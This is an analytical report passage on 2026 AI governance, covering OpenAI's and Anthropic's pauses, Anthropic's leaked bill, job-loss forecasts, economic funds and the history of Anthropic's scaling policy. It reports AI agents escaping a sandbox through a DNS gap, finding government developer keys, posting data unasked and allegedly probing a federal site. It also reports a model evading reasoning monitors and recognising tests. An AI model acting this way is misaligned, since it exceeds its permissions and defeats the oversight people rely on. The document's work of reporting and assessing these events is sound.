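Altman promised less than he recommended. He said OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again. He asked governments for common standards for testing models' abilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid reporting of incidents, and said the standards shouldn't entrench established companies. Within a few minutes of warning the diplomats about the technology's dangers, he mentioned that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem,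 one of the most famous in mathematics.

Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to ABC News. He asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments couldn't ignore the companies' leaders "because they are right".

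The US government disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global institutions. President Trump had dismissed talk of a risk to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. After meeting Xi Jinping that week, he agreed to share information about AI's dangers but told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

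Without federal rules, a slowdown depended on what companies would do alone or together. OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with other companies, including Anthropic and Google, about pausing development. They also argued for independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked for evaluations before release, security requirements and "pacing the frontier", but said the company's concrete proposals for pacing would come later.

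The table sets out the two companies' positions by kind.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stopped using some riskier training environments for several weeks, but not training as a whole | Paused training of its most capable models, first in the summer and again from September 25 |
| Slower pace | Asked every frontier company to slow down, but named no rate | Said it would slow down alone again when necessary |
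| Conditional offer | Supported a pause in June if leading companies in several countries stopped too | Discussed a pause with competitors |
| Request for law | Evaluators inside every frontier company, and limits on the rate of progress | Testing before release, security requirements and incident reporting |
| Promise to act alone | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Keep training paused until it had additional safeguards |

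### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI slowed model development in the summer because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 7 that the company couldn't rule this out, so it paused some work and slowed Astra down. OpenAI described the slowdown on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had also moved resources toward safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

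Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to strengthen the model's safeguards rather than withhold it. The framework delayed a major product, which is some evidence against the idea that safety frameworks never affect the rest of a company's work, though the delay was short.

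The autumn pause began with a smaller accident on September 20, when an agent was doing a search task in a training run, using a stored copy of the web instead of the real internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report.

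OpenAI stopped that training run. On September 25 it announced that it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a finished model, so OpenAI had also stopped letting its best models use tools. ChatGPT and the service for developers kept running. The pause would last until OpenAI had checked that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

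OpenAI said its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Under the rule Altman gave the Security Council, a company whose safety case has failed shouldn't be training the model, so the pause followed that rule. Altman spoke three days after the escape, and the public learned of it two days later.

Earlier on the day it announced the pause, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site.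 OpenAI hasn't confirmed that.

On October 23 OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause and the restart were announced exactly four weeks apart, but the pause may have been a little shorter, since training had already resumed by the second announcement.

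The Associated Press, Reuters and IANS all cite OpenAI's own statements as their source for the pause. People outside the company can't see whether a training run is going on in a data center, or what else the chips are doing, though they can see whether ChatGPT is working. OpenAI also decided for itself that it had met its conditions for restarting. The incident that led to the pause is easier to believe, because a company has little reason to invent an escape by its own model.

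If the pause happened as described, it's better evidence of care than the one in the summer. The summer pause followed an attack on another business, but this one followed only an agent reaching a chatbot, and a careless company would be unlikely to stop work on its best models for four weeks over that. OpenAI may have wanted something reassuring to announce alongside the same day's news about government websites, which weakens this argument, but a two-week pause would probably have been enough for that purpose.

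### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The leak let people compare what Anthropic asked for in its essays with the details of the bill's legal language, which would determine how much a company has to do.

Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, independent evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws.

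In rough outline, the draft would have had an evaluator assess whether a model had dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards. If it did, the Commerce Department would take the assessment to a federal court, where a judge would decide whether the danger was serious and imminent enough to block the model. The model would stay available while the government made its case, whereas the aviation regulators Amodei had held up as an example in June can ground an airplane before hearing the airline's objections.

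Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics that weekend. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted his answer with objections. Cimino said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to become law. He said the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could be turned into policy language.

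Cimino said a court should be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as courts can already act quickly on workplace dangers, but that the power needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that US workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He also worried that the evaluator, which the company would choose, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

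Cimino noted that the draft took its definition of catastrophic risk from California law. Mowshowitz thought that definition had always been a compromise, and that the Hugging Face attack had since strengthened the case for a lower threshold. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to revisit the definition.

Anthropic's largest concession was on state laws. It said the draft's wording on them was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Cimino wanted it to be clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Since 2024 Anthropic had said that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and Mowshowitz thought the draft was not strong enough to qualify.

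A company that wants Congress to pass a bill has reason to draft one that skeptical members might accept. But it's also common to ask for more in a first draft than you expect to get, and Anthropic seems to have asked for less than Amodei was recommending in public. The draft's vagueness on state laws and the heavy burden it placed on the government would both have suited Anthropic's business. That doesn't show bad faith, but it's a reason to judge Anthropic more by its legal drafts than by its essays.

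### Inspectors and an accord

Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that the law should mainly set a minimum standard, which states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

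This position was better than the leaked draft's, and Anthropic had reached it within about six weeks of the leak. But it is still an outline in an essay, and in October advocates had found that the problem was the gap between an essay and a bill.

Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. This makes the June offer look less meaningful, because if Anthropic thinks a joint pause is infeasible, it can support one without much fear of having to go through with it. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since a company can agree to do something if everyone else does and still think they never will.

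Anthropic did start to carry out its one unilateral promise. Amodei wrote that it had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access. He had described the role in September and named METR as an example. Bank supervisors already work this way inside the banks they oversee. The arrangement could be much more valuable than another system card, because evaluators who see training as it happens could check whether a company has really paused, slowed or ignored a warning. How much the public learns depends on what the evaluators may publish. An assessment released on November 5 left out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic withheld it.

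Evaluators also have to be able to say unwelcome things without losing their access. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. This is one reason Amodei wanted governments to require the same arrangement of every frontier company.

The White House moved some way toward this. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. That fell short of requiring them, but it was a notable change for an administration whose president had called the danger a hoax. Amodei also welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House had announced in September.

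### New models, and staff who doubt them

Both companies released stronger models in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, two weeks after it announced its share-sale filing and ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November, about three weeks after it said it had resumed training.

Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The previous record was 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point increase equaled roughly four months of progress at that rate. Epoch found that the increase exceeded the earlier trend. METR separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

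None of this looks like a slowdown, but it is weak evidence against one, because the November models were probably well under way when Amodei published his September essay, and he had warned that progress would "still seem fast". That caveat is reasonable, but it makes the promise hard to break, because without a stated rate a company can call almost any speed slower than it might have been.

OpenAI had said it might need to slow down when monitoring got worse, a concern Pachocki had raised, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was harder to monitor in some respects. OpenAI's system card found that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). The model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI also reported that the new models did about as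 well as the previous one on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces.

On November 24, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

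OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither response was a promise to slow down.

Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, and it also applies to Anthropic's own plan. A company that delays a model's release may appear to be slowing down while its researchers use that model to build the next one faster. Amodei had named AI that builds AI as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and that can happen without customers using the model. Counting releases would then not show whether a company had slowed down, which makes access for evaluators more important.

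### Positioning or a real change

Skeptics can point to a sequence of events that suited Anthropic well. It called for the industry to slow down while the company was in the lead, promised inspections but did not commit to a particular speed, and circulated a bill with a high bar for blocking models. It then released its strongest public model and completed its record share sale. Most of its requests would either bind its competitors equally or depend on governments that showed little interest.

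But some of the autumn's events make little sense as preparation for a share sale. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want a researcher to tell millions of people that it was acting irresponsibly, or to want its alignment lead to agree with him and say there was no plan. Companies about to sell shares usually try to keep such people quiet. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company also creates a lasting risk of embarrassment. A company interested only in the sale could have avoided that risk by promising a report instead.

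The positioning explanation fits OpenAI less well. Before it paused training in September, the company had ruled out a share sale in 2026, so it had no imminent listing to protect. It still plans to sell shares, though, and its models had caused more trouble than any other company's, so it had a reputation to repair. Its conduct looks most like a real change forced by accidents. It stopped work when something went wrong, and Altman's general warnings seem to have followed the accidents rather than led to the pauses.

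The evidence that Anthropic has changed is stronger for openness than for speed. It let evaluators in, and after the leak it moved toward the critics on state laws. Both suggest that pressure from staff and safety advocates has some effect on the company. It hasn't shown that it will give up any of its lead, and its leaders have argued fairly consistently that it shouldn't do so alone. That stated position is close to Coxon's description of the company in his complaint that each company would keep racing because it expected the others to.

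## Warnings about lost jobs and what the companies do about them

AI companies' claims about employment are easier to test than their claims about extinction, because governments count jobs every month. But executives seldom specify which jobs they mean, so testing the employment claims still isn't easy.

### What the executives predicted

In the best-known forecast, Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. In his January 2026 essay, he again warned of sweeping job losses, and also of a concentration of wealth in Silicon Valley, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief*.

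The forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030. Its unemployment figure is easy to check. The US labor force has about 170 million people, so 10% unemployment would put about 17 million out of work, some 10 million more than in November 2026. Its claim about entry-level jobs is harder to check because the government doesn't publish a count of "entry-level white-collar jobs". Anyone checking it would have to decide whether to count both trainee accountants and call center workers, and whether a job has disappeared if a company merely stops hiring for it.

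In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI might handle almost all coding tasks within a year, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his forecast was slightly early but right about the direction. However, the forecast was about tasks, and AI can take over most of what people in a job used to do without eliminating the job. Anthropic still employs many engineers.

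Anthropic has since become more cautious. Its Economic Policy Framework, published in June 2026, says it is difficult to forecast how quickly AI will reduce the demand for human work. It makes recommendations for unemployment of roughly 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level without predicting which will occur. That is reasonable for planning, but it means no outcome could prove the framework wrong.

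Sam Altman wrote in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that whole classes of jobs would go away, but that the world would get richer quickly enough to consider new policies. He gave no number or date. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Huang expects AI to change everybody's job, eliminate some and create others, because companies that become more productive tend to hire more people. That prediction would fit almost any labor market. Huang also has a commercial reason to be hopeful about AI.

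Microsoft's product name "Copilot" suggests that a person remains in charge, but Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. That period ends in August 2027, well before Amodei's deadline. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence, while competitors wanted to automate all valuable work. His statement describes Meta's intentions and doesn't show how employers will use its models.

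### Warning workers and selling to employers

Critics say that AI companies' warnings about lost jobs are also advertisements, and unusually persuasive ones, because they appear in the news and seem to go against the company's interest. A warning that AI can do entry-level office work may make a junior analyst worry about paying the rent, but it may also give the analyst's employer a reason to buy AI.

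The companies' sales messages give the critics some support. In January 2026, within days of Amodei's essay, Anthropic released plug-ins that let Claude do legal, financial and marketing work, including reviewing contracts, which law firms often give to junior lawyers. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI reported that leading models could do the tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but noted that these figures left out the cost of human oversight and that jobs involve more than a list of tasks. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that a Microsoft executive had told staff AI saved the company over $500 million in its call centers in a year. Microsoft had announced about 9,000 layoffs the week before.

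Anthropic wrote in its June framework, "We are not seeking job displacement", and said it was working with customers to make it easier to retrain and redeploy staff. It also conceded that voluntary action is no substitute for rules that hold every company to the same standard. Anthropic could support its work with customers by publishing how many have retrained and redeployed staff, or by offering those customers better prices.

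Amodei replies to critics that silence would be worse. He wrote in June that he wasn't "trying to be a 'prophet of doom'" but wanted policymakers and businesses to have "the best chance to adapt and respond" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). This is a good argument, because a company that expected huge job losses and told only its customers would be behaving much worse than one that told everybody. Amodei also suggested funding a universal basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes. Proposing these taxes isn't an obvious way to sell software, but it costs Anthropic nothing until Congress passes them.

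Even a sincere warning isn't much help if people can't act on it. A student can't decide whether to study law from a warning about "half of entry-level white-collar jobs". The Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, is more useful. Anthropic says on its *Economics* page that the index tracks how people use AI tools around the world and in every sector of the economy, and it publishes regular reports on the index. Researchers can use it to see which kinds of work people give to Claude and how that changes.

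In September 2025 Anthropic reported from this data that 77% of businesses' use of Claude through its API involved automation, where the customer hands over a whole task, compared with about half of use in the Claude app. Automation is therefore a large part of what Anthropic's business customers pay for. The index doesn't show whether anyone was laid off, and it leaves out people who use other companies' models. Companies connect software to an API largely to automate things, and some of the tasks may be ones that nobody did before.

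### The $200 million and the fellowships

Most of Anthropic's proposals are for the government to carry out. At 5% unemployment, it recommends training grants, easier occupational licensing, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. It would also widen access to investment accounts meant to give people capital before they need help, and let those accounts hold more than index funds. That could give ordinary people a stake in AI companies and those companies more buyers for their shares. At 10%, it would prioritize more generous unemployment insurance. Beyond that, Anthropic is less certain, but mentions basic income and public ownership of shares.

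Anthropic said it was willing to help fund these responses, and pledged $350 million alongside the framework. Of this, $200 million is for an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay outside researchers to study which policies work. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says the fund will mainly support projects costing $5 million to $30 million, so $200 million would pay for about 7 to 40 of them. Anthropic's earlier awards were much smaller, offering researchers $10,000 to $50,000 each.

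Some of the ideas are ambitious. One is a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected retraining programs to test whether they could handle a real wave of layoffs. Others would guarantee jobs to the long-term unemployed, or pay people a livable income for years and measure how it affected their families and how they spent their time. These experiments are expensive. A $30 million grant would pay only about 830 people $1,000 a month for three years, before any research costs.

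That makes the money useful for research but trivial as help for displaced workers. It is also a small sum for Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company increased its advertising spending by more than $200 million in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, nearly all of which are for computing power and infrastructure, would fall due in the year after September. That is $194 million a day, about as much as Anthropic has pledged for this research.

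Anthropic published the research agenda and invited proposals on July 22. In late November its *Economic Futures* page still listed the five research priorities but no grants. Four months isn't long to choose between multimillion-dollar experiments, and a rushed choice would probably be worse. But a three-year experiment that starts in 2027 won't finish until 2030, the year Amodei's forecast period ends. Anthropic seems aware of the problem, since it wants researchers to publish findings at key milestones instead of waiting until the end.

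The other $150 million is for Claude Corps, which will pay 1,000 people to spend a year helping nonprofits use Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) presents the program as part of AI companies' responsibility to "invest directly in the workers absorbing the change". Each fellow earns $85,000 and doesn't need a college degree, according to Constantin's *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits* (2026). Salaries would therefore take about $85 million. At least 400 host organizations will also get $10,000 each and free Claude credits, according to Gamboa's *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (2026).

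The fellowship is a good job for the people who get it, but it selects people early in their careers who are enthusiastic about AI, not people who have lost work to it. It also introduces hundreds of organizations to Anthropic's product. The first group was due to start in October 2026, and Anthropic will evaluate the program after its first year, so meaningful results can't come before late 2027. The share of fellows with good jobs a year after leaving, compared with the share among similar applicants Anthropic turned down, would be a much more useful measure than the number of fellows placed.

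### The Public Benefit Fund

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund could be hundreds of times larger. Anthropic announced on October 18 that it would commit 5% of its shares to the Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic said the Fund might, for example, help with job losses, and that it might make large donations to nonprofits or distribute money directly to particular groups of people.

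Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) values the whole company at the price investors paid in the November share sale. The valuation is fully diluted, so it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Five percent of $1.5 trillion is $75 billion, or 375 times the research fund. If the baseline were also $1.5 trillion and Anthropic's value rose by half to $2.25 trillion, the board could raise the stake to 7%, and the Fund would more than double to $157.5 billion.

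The value of a 5% stake depends on the valuation used. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used a closing price of $97 but a lower total valuation, presumably because it left out shares not yet issued. At that valuation, 5% would be worth $65 billion. The next day the shares closed at $88.91, and the fall in price alone would have cut the stake's value by about $5.4 billion, or 27 times the research fund.

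Displaced workers would get money from the shares only if the Fund sold them, or gave them away and the recipients sold them. Selling $75 billion of shares quickly could push the price down, so the Fund would probably have to sell them over many years. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 in its public offering. That comes to about $93.5 billion, the biggest share sale in history, and the Fund's stake would be about 80% as large.

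The Fund's legal form doesn't require it to sell its shares at any particular speed. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which on $75 billion would be $3.75 billion. Anthropic instead chose a limited liability company that it wholly owns, saying this would let it switch between forms of giving. That is an advantage if the Fund wants to pay people directly, but it also keeps the shares under Anthropic's control until the Fund parts with them. Anthropic ruled out using them for lobbying or political giving.

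Three days after the announcement, Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic owns the Fund, so whoever controls Anthropic ultimately controls the Fund, and people who lose their jobs to AI have no vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so they can choose the other three. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

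Some people object to the Fund for the opposite reason. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic’s Job Is to Build Better AI*, disagreed that the company should further the public good at all. Shareholders do bear the cost, because new shares for the Fund would shrink everyone else's stake in the company. But Anthropic announced the plan a month before it sold shares to the public, so those investors knew about it when they bought.

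### Courses, certificates and a public wealth fund

OpenAI has put more emphasis on helping people find work. In September 2025 Fidji Simo, one of its top executives, said the company would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, with Walmart among its partners. OpenAI also planned to open a jobs platform by mid-2026 to match people with those skills to employers. The announcement gave targets but no budget, so it is hard to compare with Anthropic's $200 million. The certification goal is easy to check, though. OpenAI launched its first courses in December 2025 and would need to issue about 2 million certificates a year to reach the target.

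A certificate shows that somebody finished a course, but not whether the course got them a job. People who sign up for training tend to be more motivated than others, so they might have done better anyway. OpenAI would need to compare what certificate holders earned a year or two later with what similar people who hadn't taken the course earned. Like Claude Corps, the courses teach people to use the company's own product. If AI did eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, certificates might mostly change who got the remaining ones.

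The public wealth fund that OpenAI has proposed goes further, because it would pay people whether or not they had the right skills. Huamani reported that by June 2026 Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a version in which the public would own part of companies such as OpenAI. President Trump also said he would talk to AI executives about "giving back" to the public. Public ownership would differ from Anthropic's Fund because elected officials could decide how to use the money. But the meeting with Sanders did not commit OpenAI to handing over a share, and the company could discuss the idea for years without doing so.

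### The labor market in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). It had been 4.3% when Anthropic published its framework in June, so the country was moving away from even the mildest of the company's three scenarios. But the report also showed that hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk slightly. We'd expect low unemployment and little hiring if companies were keeping their staff but not replacing people who left. That would hurt new graduates most, although a weak economy could have the same effect without AI.

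Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers typically lay off or discharge each month. Goldman saw AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. It also estimated that data center construction had raised employment by 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs don't cancel out the layoffs, because a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, and because the layoff figure is a total over three and a half years while the construction figure is a number of jobs at one time.

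The 208,000 figure could be too high because companies choose which reason to give for layoffs. Telling investors that AI has made workers unnecessary sounds much better than admitting to weak sales or overhiring during the pandemic. Altman said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. A company may also cut staff to pay for data centers and call this an AI layoff, even though AI has not taken over the work.

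The count of layoffs attributed to AI could also be too low. It leaves out companies that stop hiring junior staff or drop their freelance translators, since neither is a layoff. Some employers probably avoid mentioning AI because the public is afraid of losing jobs to it. Others may not know that AI is responsible. If a marketing agency's clients start writing their own copy with ChatGPT, the agency may just see fewer orders and blame the economy.

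Better evidence comes from comparing similar workers whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up. Amodei was worried about these young workers. The decline is far smaller than the half he warned of, but it could easily fail to show up in the national unemployment rate.

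None of this shows whether the longer forecasts are right. Amodei's has more than three years left, and companies often take years to reorganize around a new technology, even when it works. The models are also improving quickly, so the 2028 models may have quite different effects from the 2025 models. High unemployment alone wouldn't prove Amodei right. A financial crisis could push unemployment to 10% by 2030 even if AI had little effect on jobs, so researchers would still need to check whether the jobs most exposed to AI had disappeared faster than other jobs.

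## Safety pledges followed over several years

AI companies' safety pledges can already be compared with what the companies did, while Amodei's forecast about jobs can't be fully checked until 2030. Several of the pledges date from 2023, and models have since reached some of the abilities those pledges covered.

To trace a pledge, start with its operative words, the part where the company says what it will do and when. Then list the later versions with their dates, and find the event that tested the pledge, such as a product release or a model reaching a dangerous ability. There are five possible outcomes:

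- Kept: the company did what it promised on time.
- Kept late: it did so after the deadline.
- Changed before the test: it rewrote or dropped the promise before the event.
- Broken: the event came while the promise was in force, and the company didn't act.
- Uncheckable: outsiders can't tell whether the event happened or whether the company acted.

Dates matter most when a company changes a pledge before an event that would test it. A company that drops a pledge two weeks before the event probably expected it, whereas a change two years earlier may reflect something the company learned. Companies also often decide for themselves whether the event has happened. If a pledge applies only to dangerous models, and the company judges which models are dangerous, it can avoid the test by judging leniently.

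### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on laboratory safety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude 2, needed ASL-2 safeguards. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

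Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The summary of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, added a much broader exception. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In 2023 Anthropic had taken nearly the opposite view, writing in a footnote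 that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic kept this part of the pledge, and since the safeguards were ready, it didn't have to pause.

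However, Anthropic had changed two related promises shortly before. One, made in 2023, was to define its ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped that promise on March 31, 2025, about seven weeks before releasing Opus 4, arguing that dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels. It added some higher thresholds at the same time.

On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees capable of theft. That's plausible, but Anthropic presumably knew by then whether it could meet the old standard.

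Anthropic has also admitted smaller lapses. In a 2024 review, still available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it acknowledged finishing a round of tests three days past its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests. The delay hardly matters, and outsiders would probably never have known about it if Anthropic hadn't told them.

### What replaced the pause

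On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

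Two weeks later Anthropic released version 3 of the policy, which removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the requirement for that explanation, and the promise to pause. Anthropic had already done some of the work by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of a company changing a promise just before it would have been tested.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a roadmap of safety goals and issue regular risk reports. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop government hackers, became recommendations for the industry.

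An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains a conditional version of the pause. Under it, Anthropic will delay development if it is about to build a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic hasn't matched their precautions.

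Neither condition covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing and arguably when the public would most want somebody to pause. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but a company can do that without a policy.

When it released version 3, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The test results were also ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe, but the results weren't strong evidence that they were dangerous either. Governments had done little, and a RAND report found that the highest level of security wasn't currently possible. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher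 safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that admitting a model had crossed a threshold under the old policy could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original goals of such policies was to make developers work on safeguards urgently. A rule that makes a company reluctant to recognize danger can defeat that goal.

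Critics thought Anthropic had given up too much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. He thought the most important remaining promises were the risk reports, the roadmap, and the requirement that executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve major advances.

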